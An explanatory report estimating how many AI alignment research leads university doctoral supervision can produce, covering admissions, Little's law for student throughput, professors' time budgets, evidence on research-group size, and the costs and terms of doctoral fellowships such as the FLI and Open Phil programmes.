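# How many alignment research leads doctoral supervision can produce

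## What is counted: professors, doctoral students and research leads

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than people. The wider field of AI safety also covers accidents, misuse and tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers work on both in companies, non-profit organisations, government institutes and universities. Many research directors in the field hold a doctorate, or PhD, which a student normally earns in a single professor's group at a university.

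The number of professors who work on alignment affects how many people will be able to direct alignment research some years from now. Estimating the size of this effect requires counting several groups separately. A safety professor is a university professor who can admit doctoral students and whose group works mainly on AI alignment or safety. Some of that professor's students graduate, some of those graduates continue to work on alignment, and some of those later direct their own research.

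### How a research doctorate works

A doctorate trains students to do research. The student joins a professor's group, often works at first on problems that the professor or older students have laid out, and over several years moves on to their own questions. The student writes up the results in a dissertation and defends it before examiners. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* (2021) contrasts this with the master's degree, which has a clear end after about eight courses over one or two years. The doctorate is more open-ended. The student graduates once the dissertation passes, and by then should be able to conceive a project and carry it out alone.

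Doctoral admission works more like hiring than like enrolment. *How Applications are Evaluated*, by professors at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes the usual procedure in American computing departments. A committee sorts the applications by topic and passes promising ones to professors who want students in that area, and those professors largely decide whom to recruit. One new assistant professor at Amherst reviewed about 100 applications, interviewed ten people and made four offers. The number of students a professor wants in a given year depends on graduations and funding. If two students are about to graduate and a grant that paid for one of them is about to end, the professor looks for one new student. An offer may not fill the place, because good applicants hold several. Michigan's computing division made 109 doctoral offers in 2025, and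 58 applicants accepted.

A smaller number of departments admit students to the department as a whole and match them with a supervisor later. Texas State University's *Doctoral Faculty*, by contrast, requires applicants to find a willing supervisor before they apply. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, explains in *How are PhD applications reviewed?* that a decision may depend on current funding and on whether the faculty have room, as well as on merit.

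An applicant therefore needs a student place, which is a position in a professor's group, with both supervision and funding, that one student holds at a time. Professors control most of these places. For example, George Mason University's *advisor selection* rules require the research supervisor in computer science to be tenured or tenure-track, meaning that they hold a permanent post or are on probation for one. Affiliated members of the graduate faculty may supervise only jointly with such a professor. Under rules like these, a senior alignment researcher at a company cannot supervise a doctoral student alone, even if they are an excellent mentor. This is why the count covers professors rather than everyone able to teach research.

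Applicants are in good supply. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that computing programmes would admit more students if they had the money and faculty to train them. It added that many students apply only to the most prestigious departments, so there may be unused capacity elsewhere. But a safety professor at a well-known university is very unlikely to be limited by a shortage of applicants.

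American students often start a doctorate straight after a four-year bachelor's degree, and they take courses and examinations before turning mainly to research. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, which draws on a professor's experience, gives about six years as typical. UC Berkeley's *About the Program* gives 5.5 to 6 years as the normal time for its doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the range for a doctorate at four to six years.

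In Britain and much of continental Europe the doctorate is shorter, commonly three to four years. Students usually arrive with a master's degree, so they have already done some of the preparation that an American programme includes. The university or the funder also often fixes the length in advance. The total time since the bachelor's degree may therefore differ much less than the length of the doctorate. For the professor, however, the years in the group matter, because that is how long the student occupies a place.

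Many doctoral graduates who want a university career next become postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, who work in someone else's group on a temporary contract while building up the publications they need for a professorship. Of the 2,037 new US doctors in computer and information sciences who reported their plans in 2023, only 16 per cent had definite plans for postdoctoral training, according to figures that the National Academies took from the national survey of doctorate recipients. Those who become postdocs wait longer before they can admit their own students.

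### Leads and contributors

A research lead, such as a professor, a team head or an organisation's research head, chooses research questions and directs other researchers. A research contributor works within a direction that someone else has set. Both terms come from a careers FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which Charlie Rogers-Smith copied into *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Shah says leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. He also counts some independent researchers as leads. The estimates use a slightly narrower definition that requires a lead to direct others, because a researcher with a good agenda but no team does not add to the field's capacity to supervise.

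Shah is himself an example of a lead. According to the profile *Rohin Shah* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, he was a doctoral student from 2014 to 2020. He began with program synthesis (methods by which a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do) and joined the center in his fourth year. He now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

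A research engineer is one example of a contributor. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco advertised for one to run experiments on large language models, build the software for training and testing them at scale, and work with the centre's researchers to turn the results into papers. Such jobs generally do not require a doctorate. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), an advertisement for a post in London, requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research.

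The two roles overlap. The CAIS engineer was to design experiments as well as run them, and Shah noted that leads need some skill in execution and contributors need some skill in choosing what to do next. Job titles are also a poor guide, so counting leads requires looking at what people do. According to Shah, DeepMind required a doctorate for research scientists but not for research engineers in 2022. Its safety team now describes the role it is hiring for as "member of technical staff", with some people closer to engineering and others closer to science.

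80,000 Hours considers the main benefit of a doctorate to be practice in setting a research agenda and carrying it out, and calls the degree "practically the default" for anyone who wants to lead. This work requires what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth months of work. Research taste is slow to learn alone, because a project may run for half a year before the researcher finds out that the idea was weak. An experienced supervisor can often see the weakness in a single meeting and explain it, so a student who brings an idea every week gets far more correction than one who waits for results. The student also has several years to try an ambitious idea, fail and try another. A contributor in a company gets excellent practice at execution but fewer chances to choose the question.

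The evidence that doctorates produce research leads is mostly that leads tend to have them. Shah reported in 2022 that most people who chose and led research projects had a doctorate, even in organisations that did not require one, which he attributed to doctorates teaching research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. Selection could explain part of the pattern, because doctoral programmes pick people who already show promise in research, and some of them would have become leads anyway. Shah could also name ten people without doctorates who were working as leads and seemed to him clearly worth funding, although he found it plausible that several would do much better work in five years if they took the degree. Rogers-Smith describes two other routes, a gradual move up from research engineer and a residency (a fixed-term training post) at a company. He thinks that mentorship from a great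 researcher, with room to practise, matters more than the degree, but that people most often find it in a doctorate. The doctorate is the usual route to leadership, but nobody has shown that it is the only effective one or measured how much it adds.

Another reason to count safety professors separately is that their students are more likely to practise judging whether a result would matter for safety, because the professor and the other students in the group care about that question. A good supervisor in any part of machine learning can teach a student to run sound experiments and judge whether an idea will work.

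Leads matter beyond their own research because contributors depend on them to pick the problem, notice when a junior colleague has gone wrong and decide what to do with a surprising result. An organisation with money and a hundred good applicants cannot use those applicants well if nobody has time to direct them. Managers and research leads told MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new safety researchers, that a senior person can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. A new lead therefore makes room for several other people, and one who becomes a professor can train more leads.

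### Students present and graduates per year

Estimating the number of future leads requires throughput, the number of doctoral students who graduate each year per professor. Throughput is a flow, and it is harder to find than the stock, the number of students present at one moment, which group web pages show. A professor with a stock of six doctoral students graduates fewer than six a year.

Little's law connects them. It bears the name of John Little, who published a proof in 1961 for queues of customers, and it holds for anything that people enter, stay in and leave:

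average number present = arrivals per year × average stay in years

In symbols, L = λW. If a group has six students on average (L) and they stay six years on average (W), one student must arrive each year (λ). One must also leave each year, since the group neither grows nor shrinks. Counting student-years shows why. Over 60 years, six places provide 360 student-years, and each student uses six, so 60 students pass through, or one a year. The result is the same whether students arrive singly or in pairs, or whether one takes four years and another eight, as long as the average is six.

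If students stayed four years, as in many European programmes, the same six places would turn over 1.5 students a year. A professor can thus raise throughput by adding places or shortening stays.

The law covers all departures, including those of students who leave without a degree. Suppose three of every four students graduate after six years and the fourth gives up after two. The average stay is then (6 + 6 + 6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 5 years, so six places give 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 departures a year. Three-quarters of these are graduations, so there are 0.9 graduates a year, compared with 1.0 if everyone finished. The number of graduates falls by only a tenth, even though a quarter of students drop out, because a student who leaves early frees the place for another. The loss would be larger if the professor could not refill the place at once, or if students gave up in their fifth year instead of their second.

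The stay in the formula has to be the time a student spends in the group. Published figures often measure a different period. The median time to degree for US computer and information science doctorates in 2023 was seven years, but the National Academies count from the start of graduate school, so those years can include a master's degree at another university.

Little's law describes long-run averages in a group of steady size, and a new group is not yet steady. A professor who starts with no students and admits one every autumn has six at the start of the sixth year, and the first graduates at the end of that year. The same delay applies to a whole country. The National Academies committee estimated that if American departments had admitted many more computing students in 2024, the extra graduates would have appeared around 2029 or 2030. It attributed the growth in computing doctorates,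 from around 2,500 in 2013 to more than 3,900 in 2023, to a steady rise in the number of students already in doctoral programs. This year's graduates were admitted about six years ago, and a professor appointed today will add to the number of students long before adding to the number of graduates.

### From professor to lead

A safety professor's appointment leads to a new research lead only after five steps. First, the professor must have places for students, which means having time to supervise them. Second, each place must be funded every year. Third, the student must finish the doctorate. Fourth, the graduate chooses where to go, which may be a safety team, an AI company's product group, a university or a job outside research. Fifth, usually some years later, the graduate becomes a lead if they start to choose the questions and direct others. Only people who complete one step reach the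 next, so the losses multiply, and generous funding cannot make up for them if hardly any graduates stay in safety research.

Graduates, alignment researchers and leads are three different counts. In an invented example, ten students graduate from safety professors' groups, six of them take jobs in alignment, and five years later two of those six direct other researchers. The lead share is the fraction of graduates who are alignment leads a stated number of years after the doctorate, which here is two in ten. Dividing by the six instead would give two in six, and multiplying that share by the number of graduates would overestimate the number of leads by two-thirds. The number of graduates also cannot be inferred from the size of the field, because many contributors never took a doctorate and some researchers took theirs in another subject.

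Who is counted also depends on the date of the count. Shah came to Berkeley for program synthesis, so a survey of new alignment students in 2014 would have missed him. A list of the alignment group's graduates in 2020 would have included him, but with no sign that he would later lead a team.

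## How many doctoral students one professor can supervise

The average professor of computing in North America has about four doctoral students. The figure comes from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly count of students and staff in computing departments in the United States and Canada. The association's *Doctoral Programs* reports 19,052 doctoral students, and its *Faculty Demographics* lists 4,791 tenure-track faculty (1,563 assistant, 1,265 associate and 1,963 full professors), which gives 3.98 students per professor.

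The student and faculty totals are reasonably comparable. Both cover the same 141 departments and schools, 133 of them in the United States, out of 226 that the association invited. Enrolment is for the academic year 2024–25, while the faculty counts probably describe autumn 2025, when the association began collecting them. In 89 departments that the association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* follows over time, the number of tenure-track professors fell by about 5 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If the whole sample shrank at that rate, dividing the number of students by the previous year's number of professors would lower the ratio to 3.8. Adding the 287 research faculty, some of whom may also supervise, would lower it to 3.75, so either correction leaves the ratio close to four.

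Professors have more students than they used to. Between 2020 and 2025, computer science doctoral enrolment grew by 25 per cent in 63 departments that reported every year, while the tenure-track faculty in the set of 89 departments grew by 12 per cent, from 2,955 to 3,318. The comparison is rough because the two sets of departments differ, but it suggests that the average professor's group grew by about a tenth. The growth may not last, since the 63 departments admitted 16 per cent fewer new computer science students in 2025 than at their peak in 2021.

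A strong university does not necessarily have more doctoral students per professor. Georgia Tech, which *U.S. News* ranks sixth in the country for AI, had 197 doctoral students in one of its computing schools in spring 2025, according to its *Facts & Rankings*. The school had 45 tenure-track professors and six more on joint appointments, an average of 3.9 students for each of the 51.

### Why groups differ so much in size

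An average of four can include groups of very different sizes. A third of the tenure-track faculty are assistant professors, who typically start with no students and add one or two a year. Some professors near retirement stop admitting students. Other professors keep their groups small because they work on theory or have just lost a grant. A few have several large grants and more good applicants than they can interview.

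Suppose ten professors have 40 students between them. Three professors have one student each, four have three, two have six and one has 13. The mean is four, yet seven of the ten professors have fewer than four students. The average student, on the other hand, is in a much larger group, because most students are by definition in the large ones:

(13 × 13 + 12 × 6 + 12 × 3 + 3 × 1) ÷ 40 = 7

Anyone who asks doctoral students how big their group is, or looks up the best-known groups, will therefore overestimate how many students a typical professor supervises. The mistake is easy to make in alignment, where a handful of groups are well known. A newly appointed safety professor may never have a group as large as one of these.

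A consistent way to count students on group pages is to divide each student equally among their supervisors, so a student with two supervisors counts as half for each. If each supervisor counted the whole student, the total would exceed the number of students. The count excludes postdocs because they already have doctorates, although they also need the professor's time.

Five group pages available in October 2026 show how wide the range is. *Our Group* describes researchers working on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), game theory and AI alignment. *Group members* and a page at NYU describe machine learning groups. Fiete Lab's *People* covers a lab combining neuroscience with computer science, and the University of Toronto's *Lab members* covers a small computer science group. In the table, a student with an outside host institution counts as shared.

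| Group | Doctoral students | Of these, shared | Count after dividing shared students |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Group* | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *Group members* | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| NYU | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fiete Lab | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |
| University of Toronto | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The five groups have 23 doctoral students, or about 19 if co-supervised students are divided among their supervisors. That is 3.8 per group, close to the national average, though with only five groups the match is partly luck. Only one group lists alignment among its topics, so the table shows how groups in computing and neighbouring fields vary, not how many students safety professors supervise. Toronto has the smallest count, with one doctoral student shared among three supervisors, but this understates the workload because the group also has three master's students who need meetings.

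A count on one day can also mislead. Three students who joined the NYU group in 2021 left in 2026, and three of its four current students started that year. The number of students barely changed, but three beginners replaced three people who were finishing their dissertations.

Students in the best-known alignment groups are harder to count from outside. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. His page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes the group's research but doesn't name its students. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists ten professors at four universities, but few of them meet the definition of a safety professor. Emma Pierson, for example, works on inequality and healthcare, and Tom Griffiths works on mathematical models of human thought. Dividing the centre's students by its ten professors therefore wouldn't show how many students a safety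 professor supervises.

### A professor's week

If a professor has enough money and applicants, time limits the size of their group. The time budget below uses assumed hours, chosen to be plausible for a research university during term.

A professor who works 50 hours a week might spend 14 of them on one course, including preparation, office hours and marking. Committees, admissions, peer review and reference letters might take another nine. The professor's own reading, writing, travel and email might take eight, and a weekly meeting of the whole group two, which leaves 17 hours.

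Each student needs a one-hour meeting every week. The professor also needs about an hour to read that student's drafts, look at results and answer messages between meetings. Finally, someone has to pay for the student, and a larger group means more grant proposals and more reports to funders. An hour a week, or roughly 50 hours a year per student, is a moderate allowance for this. If A is the time available and m, r and f are the weekly hours per student for meetings, reading and fundraising, the largest group the professor can supervise properly is

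N = A ÷ (m + r + f) = 17 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 5.7

A professor has time for five students, with two hours left over. Taking more students means spending less time on something, and fundraising is hard to cut because the students' pay depends on it. The table shows the time left for each student after an hour of fundraising.

| Students | Hours a week for each student | What the hours allow |
|---|---|---|
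| 3 | 4.7 | A long meeting and close work on drafts or code |
| 5 | 2.4 | An hour's meeting and more than an hour of reading |
| 6 | 1.8 | An hour's meeting and 50 minutes of reading |
| 8 | 1.1 | An hour's meeting and about seven minutes of reading |
| 9 | 0.9 | Less than an hour in total |
| 12 | 0.4 | 25 minutes in total |

If the minimum is a one-hour meeting with every student every week, the professor can't keep to it with nine students. The meetings get worse before that. With eight students, the professor arrives having read almost nothing, so the student spends much of the hour explaining what happened since last week. That leaves less time to discuss whether the idea is any good, which is the part of supervision that teaches research taste.

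A first-year student may need three hours of supervision a week and a student finishing a dissertation only one, so a group with students at every stage is easier to supervise than a group of beginners. Supervising is harder for new professors. Their first two or three students all arrive within a couple of years, so the group has no experienced students. The professors haven't supervised before either, and they are often preparing courses for the first time.

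The number of students a professor can supervise depends heavily on teaching. In a term without a course, the professor has 31 hours available instead of 17, which is enough for ten students. A second course that takes ten hours leaves seven, enough for two. Students need supervision every term, so the busiest term sets the limit. If every student had an outside fellowship and fundraising took no time, the professor could supervise eight students instead of five. A funder who wants existing professors to supervise more alignment students could therefore consider paying for their release from teaching, where the university allows it. On these assumptions, release from one course in every teaching term makes room for four or five more students, almost as many as a second professor would add, without the need to recruit one.

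Prospective students take up professors' time too. Hadfield-Menell asks them to fill in a form instead of emailing him, and says he gets too many inquiries to meet them outside the normal admissions process.

### Whether larger groups do worse research

The time budget shows when a professor has little time for each student, but not whether the research gets worse as a result. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, examined this in British biology. They emailed 2,849 heads of research groups to ask how many people worked in each group. They analysed 398 replies from heads who had been at the same university for five years, and counted the papers each had published in that time.

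The average group had 7.3 members including its head, with 3.0 doctoral students and 2.1 postdocs, and had published 22 papers. The number of papers rose roughly with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48 per cent more. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers.

These diminishing returns look like a sign of overloaded supervisors, but Cook and colleagues found a better explanation. When they fitted a straight line to the data it did about as well as a curve:

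papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the head

On this line the head accounts for about ten papers, and each further member adds about two, whatever the group's size. A group of five publishes 17.7 papers, or 3.5 per person, and a group of 15 publishes 36.7, or 2.4 per person. Output per person falls because the head's ten papers are spread over more people. If overload were severe, the line should bend downwards for large groups, and it did not. But most of the groups had fewer than ten members, so the data provide little evidence about very large ones, and the authors noted that they could not tell how much the head contributes there.

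The study has other weaknesses as evidence about a limit. Heads who are good at research attract both money and people, so part of the link between group size and papers may exist because productive groups grow. Small or unproductive groups may have been less likely to reply. One reviewer had reservations about the statistics in the submitted version but doubted that the results would change much, according to PeerJ's *Review History*.

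Papers are a poor measure of training. A student can become an author on several papers by running experiments somebody else designed, and learn little about choosing a research question. Each doctoral student added 1.5 papers over five years and each postdoc 3.5, which is unsurprising given the postdocs' extra experience. Groups with more doctoral students also published in journals with slightly fewer citations per article. A funder who wanted only papers would hire postdocs, but the purpose here is to train doctoral students to become research leads, even if they publish less.

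Cook and colleagues concluded that science funders should support more group heads with small groups, unless the other members cost less than a fifth as much as a head. They also noted that appointing more heads would probably lower their average quality. The advice assumes that there are more people to appoint. In alignment, where universities may struggle to find people ready to run a safety group, the number of graduates per professor matters more than the output per group member. The straight-line result implies that a professor who goes from four students to eight gets roughly twice as much work from students, even though the average output per person falls. Larger groups are therefore a reasonable response to a shortage of professors, as long as the students still get enough attention to learn.

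Kenna and Berche, in *Managing research quality*, were less optimistic about size. In their mathematical model, the quality of a group's research rises with the number of researchers up to a threshold, the upper critical mass. Above it, extra members improve quality very little, because large groups tend to split into smaller ones. Some biology laboratories split on purpose. *Question of the month* (2015), on the biology website The Node, describes laboratories of several dozen people where senior postdocs run smaller groups under the overall head. Students in these laboratories get most of their feedback from the postdoc, so a professor with 30 people may personally give weekly feedback to no more of them than other professors do.

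### What carries over from biology to machine learning

The general pattern probably carries over to machine learning. There, as in biology, a good professor contributes ideas that the students would not have had, and an extra student adds to the work the group can do. The biology figures for papers per person do not apply, because the biology papers had 9.3 authors on average and the two fields differ in how much work usually goes into a paper.

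The largest difference is how many postdocs are available to help students. The British biology groups had about two postdocs for every three doctoral students, while the computing departments in the Taulbee Survey had 532 postdocs and 19,052 doctoral students, or one for every 36. A biology student whose experiment fails can often ask a postdoc in the same room, but most computing students have to ask another student or wait for the professor. The steady gain of two papers per extra member in biology may depend partly on those postdocs, so a computing professor with no postdocs could reach the limit with fewer students.

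Many machine learning experiments finish in hours or days, while some biology experiments take months. A machine learning student can therefore spend many experiments on a wrong approach between monthly meetings, which makes weekly meetings more valuable. However, machine learning students usually do not need a professor or technician to teach them to operate delicate equipment, and the whole group can look at the same code and results from anywhere.

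### How a professor can take more students

Two professors who fully share the supervision of their students can supervise fewer in total than if they worked separately, because both attend every meeting. Suppose they split the reading and the fundraising. Each then spends two hours a week on a student instead of three, so each has time for eight students instead of five. But both are supervising the same eight students, and separately they could have supervised ten.

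Sharing a student helps alignment when one of the professors has room for another. A machine learning professor with funding and only three students could take a fourth who wants to work on alignment and supervise most of the technical work. A safety professor would then join every second meeting and advise on whether the project matters for safety. That might take the safety professor an hour a week instead of three. The student may get contradictory advice, and the project may drift towards the interests of whoever controls the money. The arrangement is still one of the cheapest ways to add places, because universities already employ the supervisors.

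Postdocs can take over part of the weekly supervision. If a postdoc spends a day a week helping four students, the professor might halve the meetings and reading for those four and save four hours a week. But the professor also has to meet the postdoc weekly and raise money for a salary higher than a student's. If the meeting takes an hour and the fundraising takes two, the professor saves only one hour. If the postdoc arrives with a fellowship, the professor saves three, enough to supervise one more student. The students may benefit beyond the hours saved, because they have someone to ask every day, but postdocs leave after two or three years and take their knowledge of the projects with them.

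Few computing professors have much help of this kind, since the Taulbee departments have only about one postdoc for every nine tenure-track professors. By contrast, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's page lists five postdocs who work with the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. The five may not all have been there at once, because the page is undated and some of its entries are old, including one that describes a professor's July 2018 move as still to come. Even so, a group with several postdocs can look after more students than the same professor could alone.

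Senior doctoral students are a cheaper source of help, since they are already in the group. Stephen Casper, for example, supervised other researchers before he finished his doctorate. In April 2025 he was a doctoral student in Hadfield-Menell's group and was leading a research stream in the MATS fellowships, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. He has since become an assistant professor at Harvard, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*.

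Mentoring takes time from the student's own dissertation. Two hours a week is about 100 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks, and a student who mentors a lot may graduate later. But mentoring is also practice in directing other people, which is part of the definition of a research lead. A professor who hands some supervision to a fourth-year student gets help with a large group and prepares that student for the next job. A professor with two students can offer less of this practice. A moderately large group may therefore be better for producing leads than the weekly hours alone suggest.

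Casper's MATS stream mostly helped people outside his supervisor's group, so it added to the field's training without adding a student place at MIT. A new assistant professor who mentors in such a programme has less time to build up a group of doctoral students. This can still be worthwhile for the field if the programme finds people who later start doctorates.

Researchers outside the university can also supervise students directly. The NYU group's page lists former members who were doctoral students at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the University of Amsterdam, hosted by Meta's research laboratory FAIR. Two of the group's current students are connected with AmiLabs and a French institution. A company researcher can provide weekly advice, and often much more computing power than a university has. The university professor still has to make sure the work adds up to a dissertation. The company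 may also change its priorities or restrict what the student can publish, which is a problem for students who need publications to graduate. In alignment, many of the most experienced researchers work at companies, so even an hour a week from some of them would add useful supervision.

AI tools could save part of the reading hour by checking code, summarising results or commenting on early drafts. If they halved it, each student would take 2.5 hours a week and the professor could supervise six students instead of five. But AI tools could also add to the professor's work. A student who runs three times as many experiments with an AI assistant brings three times as many results to the meeting, and someone has to decide which are worth following up. Tools that help students carry out research faster do not necessarily reduce the time a supervisor spends on judgment, which is the skill a future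 research lead most needs to learn.

Six students is a reasonable central estimate for an established safety professor at a research university. This is above the national average, which includes professors with very few students, and leaves enough time for a weekly meeting and some reading. Four is a reasonable low estimate, and ten is possible for a professor who teaches little or has several capable mentors in the group. These figures don't apply in the first years after a professor is appointed, while the group is still growing.

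## How student places are paid for

American computing departments rarely expect doctoral students to pay their own way. Funding covers tuition and a yearly living stipend for as long as the doctorate lasts. It usually comes from a research assistantship, a teaching assistantship, a fellowship or a doctoral centre with its own block of funding. The source matters for alignment because it affects who chooses the student and who chooses the research topic.

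### Who pays and who chooses the topic

Under a research assistantship, the professor's grant pays the student's stipend and tuition, and the student works on the project it supports. This suits everyone if the project is also the student's dissertation. But the funder agreed to a particular topic, so a student on a medical imaging grant who becomes interested in alignment may have to finish the imaging work first. Many grants last about three years, half the length of an American doctorate, so the professor has to win another before the student graduates.

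A student paid as a teaching assistant marks coursework and leads classes for the department. The student is freer to choose a research topic, because no grant depends on the work, but has less time to pursue it. Fifteen hours of teaching a week over two 15-week terms comes to 450 hours a year, or about 11 working weeks. Professors often use teaching posts to keep students in their groups between grants.

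A fellowship goes to a named student and usually does not depend on the supervisor's grants. The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, for example, is open to students in many sciences. It covers three years, so the student needs other funding for the rest of the doctorate.

A block-funded doctoral centre receives one large grant to train several yearly intakes of students on a common theme. The centre recruits the students, often before matching them with supervisors. Professors do not have to raise money for each student, but they have less control over which students they supervise. This model is common in Britain, where the main public funder is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

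Many students rely on more than one source of funding. A student might have a university fellowship in the first year, teach in the second and work as a research assistant for the remaining four. An outside fellowship that starts in the first year therefore saves money for the university as well as the professor.

### What one place costs

The budget below is for a research assistant at MIT, in a group such as Hadfield-Menell's. MIT's published tuition is more than $60,000 a year, and the other amounts are rounded assumptions. Overhead is a percentage that the university adds to a grant's spending to pay for buildings and administration. US federal rules exclude tuition from that calculation, so the assumed rate of 60 per cent applies only to the stipend, computing and travel. The last column shows the cost if the university charges the grant only half the tuition, as some universities do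 for research assistants.

| Yearly cost | Grant pays full tuition | Grant pays half |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tuition | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Computing and travel | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Overhead | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Total for one year | $156,000 | $126,000 |
| Total for six years | $936,000 | $756,000 |

The student receives at most 40 per cent of the grant money spent. A professor with six students would need $756,000 to $936,000 every year. The budget leaves out health insurance and pay rises, so the real cost could be higher.

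Computing is the least certain item. A student who studies small models or works on theory may need very little, while one who trains large language models could spend $10,000 in a few weeks. Anthropic gives each researcher in its fellows programme, which does not require a doctorate, about $15,000 of computing a month. A doctoral student who used that much for two months of the year would exceed the budget by $20,000, or by $32,000 with overhead.

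A British place is much cheaper. UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* gives a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026–27, a total of £27,043. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* also lists rates for later years, though these may change. At those rates, four years from autumn 2026 would cost about £110,000 for a student who qualifies for the home fee. Overseas students at Warwick face a first-year fee of £25,290 or £33,110, depending on the fee band. A funder who paid the whole overseas fee would spend between £198,000 and £229,000 over four years, about twice the cost of a home student.

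The home student costs about $149,000, assuming $1.35 to the pound. Six years of stipend and half tuition at MIT cost $480,000, more than three times as much. Part of the gap comes from the shorter British degree, and British students have often already paid for a master's degree. The home fee also probably does not cover the full cost of supervision and buildings. Even so, a funder with a fixed budget could support far more students in Britain if British universities had enough safety professors to supervise them.

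### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, created a fellowship named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin for doctoral students in the field. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. Fellows in the United States, Britain and Canada also receive a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing.

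The stipend and research fund come to $250,000 over five years. Full tuition at $60,000 a year would add $300,000, so a fellow at MIT could cost the institute $550,000, while one at a university with low fees might cost half that. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* reproduces a call that describes a less generous stipend, which matches the doctoral programme's own up to $40,000. If a department pays $50,000, as in the MIT budget, the other $10,000 has to come from elsewhere.

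The fellowship is for research on existential safety, which the institute defines as work on how AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction and how to prevent it. Examples include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and making sure AI systems have no incentive to deceive the people overseeing them. Research on preventing collisions between self-driving cars qualifies only if it is part of a wider plan to reduce existential risk.

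The institute lists 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. It lists six of them under UC Berkeley. It lists no class of 2026, although a round of applications closed in November 2025. If the institute added two fellows a year and funded each for five years, it would support ten students at a time, few enough for two established safety professors to supervise.

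Fellows must also accept a condition on jobs they take within two years of completing the fellowship. If they join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, they agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both sides. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It considers moving from the fellowship to such a company harmful, even to join its safety team.

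The condition could affect who applies. A student who expects to stay in a university gives up nothing, while one who hopes to join a company's safety team would be accepting a large pay cut. The condition may therefore keep more graduates in universities and non-profit organisations, where some could become safety professors. It may also put off strong applicants who want to keep their options open and can get ordinary funding from their department. It could discourage careers like that of Rohin Shah, who now leads a safety team at one of the named companies.

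Applications are closed for now, and the institute says it will take none in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. It gives no date for a decision. It has posted the same notice for its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The notice includes no cuts to existing awards, but a student who starts in autumn 2027 will probably have to find funding elsewhere.

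### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, an older and larger programme for doctoral students in machine learning, had already stopped announcing new classes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, ran the fellowship. It offered up to five years of support on terms much like the institute's, with a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for research expenses (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*).

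The programme chose 40 students over five years, starting with seven in 2018 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*). The table combines the 2018 figure with the totals in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, its announcement of the 2020 class, its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The last column is the total divided by the number of fellows.

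| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total over five years | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

These averages are a poor guide to the price of a full place. On the 2022 terms, five years of stipend and research money alone would cost $250,000, but the average for that class was $167,000 per fellow. One reason is that Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the 11 fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute. If the $1.84 million covers only Open Philanthropy's half for those five, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 fellows, at about $216,000 each. Some fellows also needed less than five years of support, such as Adam Gleave, who was already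 in his fifth year at Berkeley.

All five shared fellows are in the institute's class of 2022. Adding that class of eight to Open Philanthropy's 11 gives 19 fellowships but only 14 people. Estimating the number of funded alignment students by adding up announcements therefore counts some of them twice.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022, and the funder's list of programmes open to applicants, from about 2023, does not include the fellowship. The programme appears to have ended without a public explanation.

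### What students can apply for now

Coefficient Giving still pays for some doctorates, but through a general programme instead of a yearly class. Its *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. People can apply at any time, and the organisation aims to decide within six weeks. It gives an example applicant, a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a doctorate in machine learning to work on AI safety.

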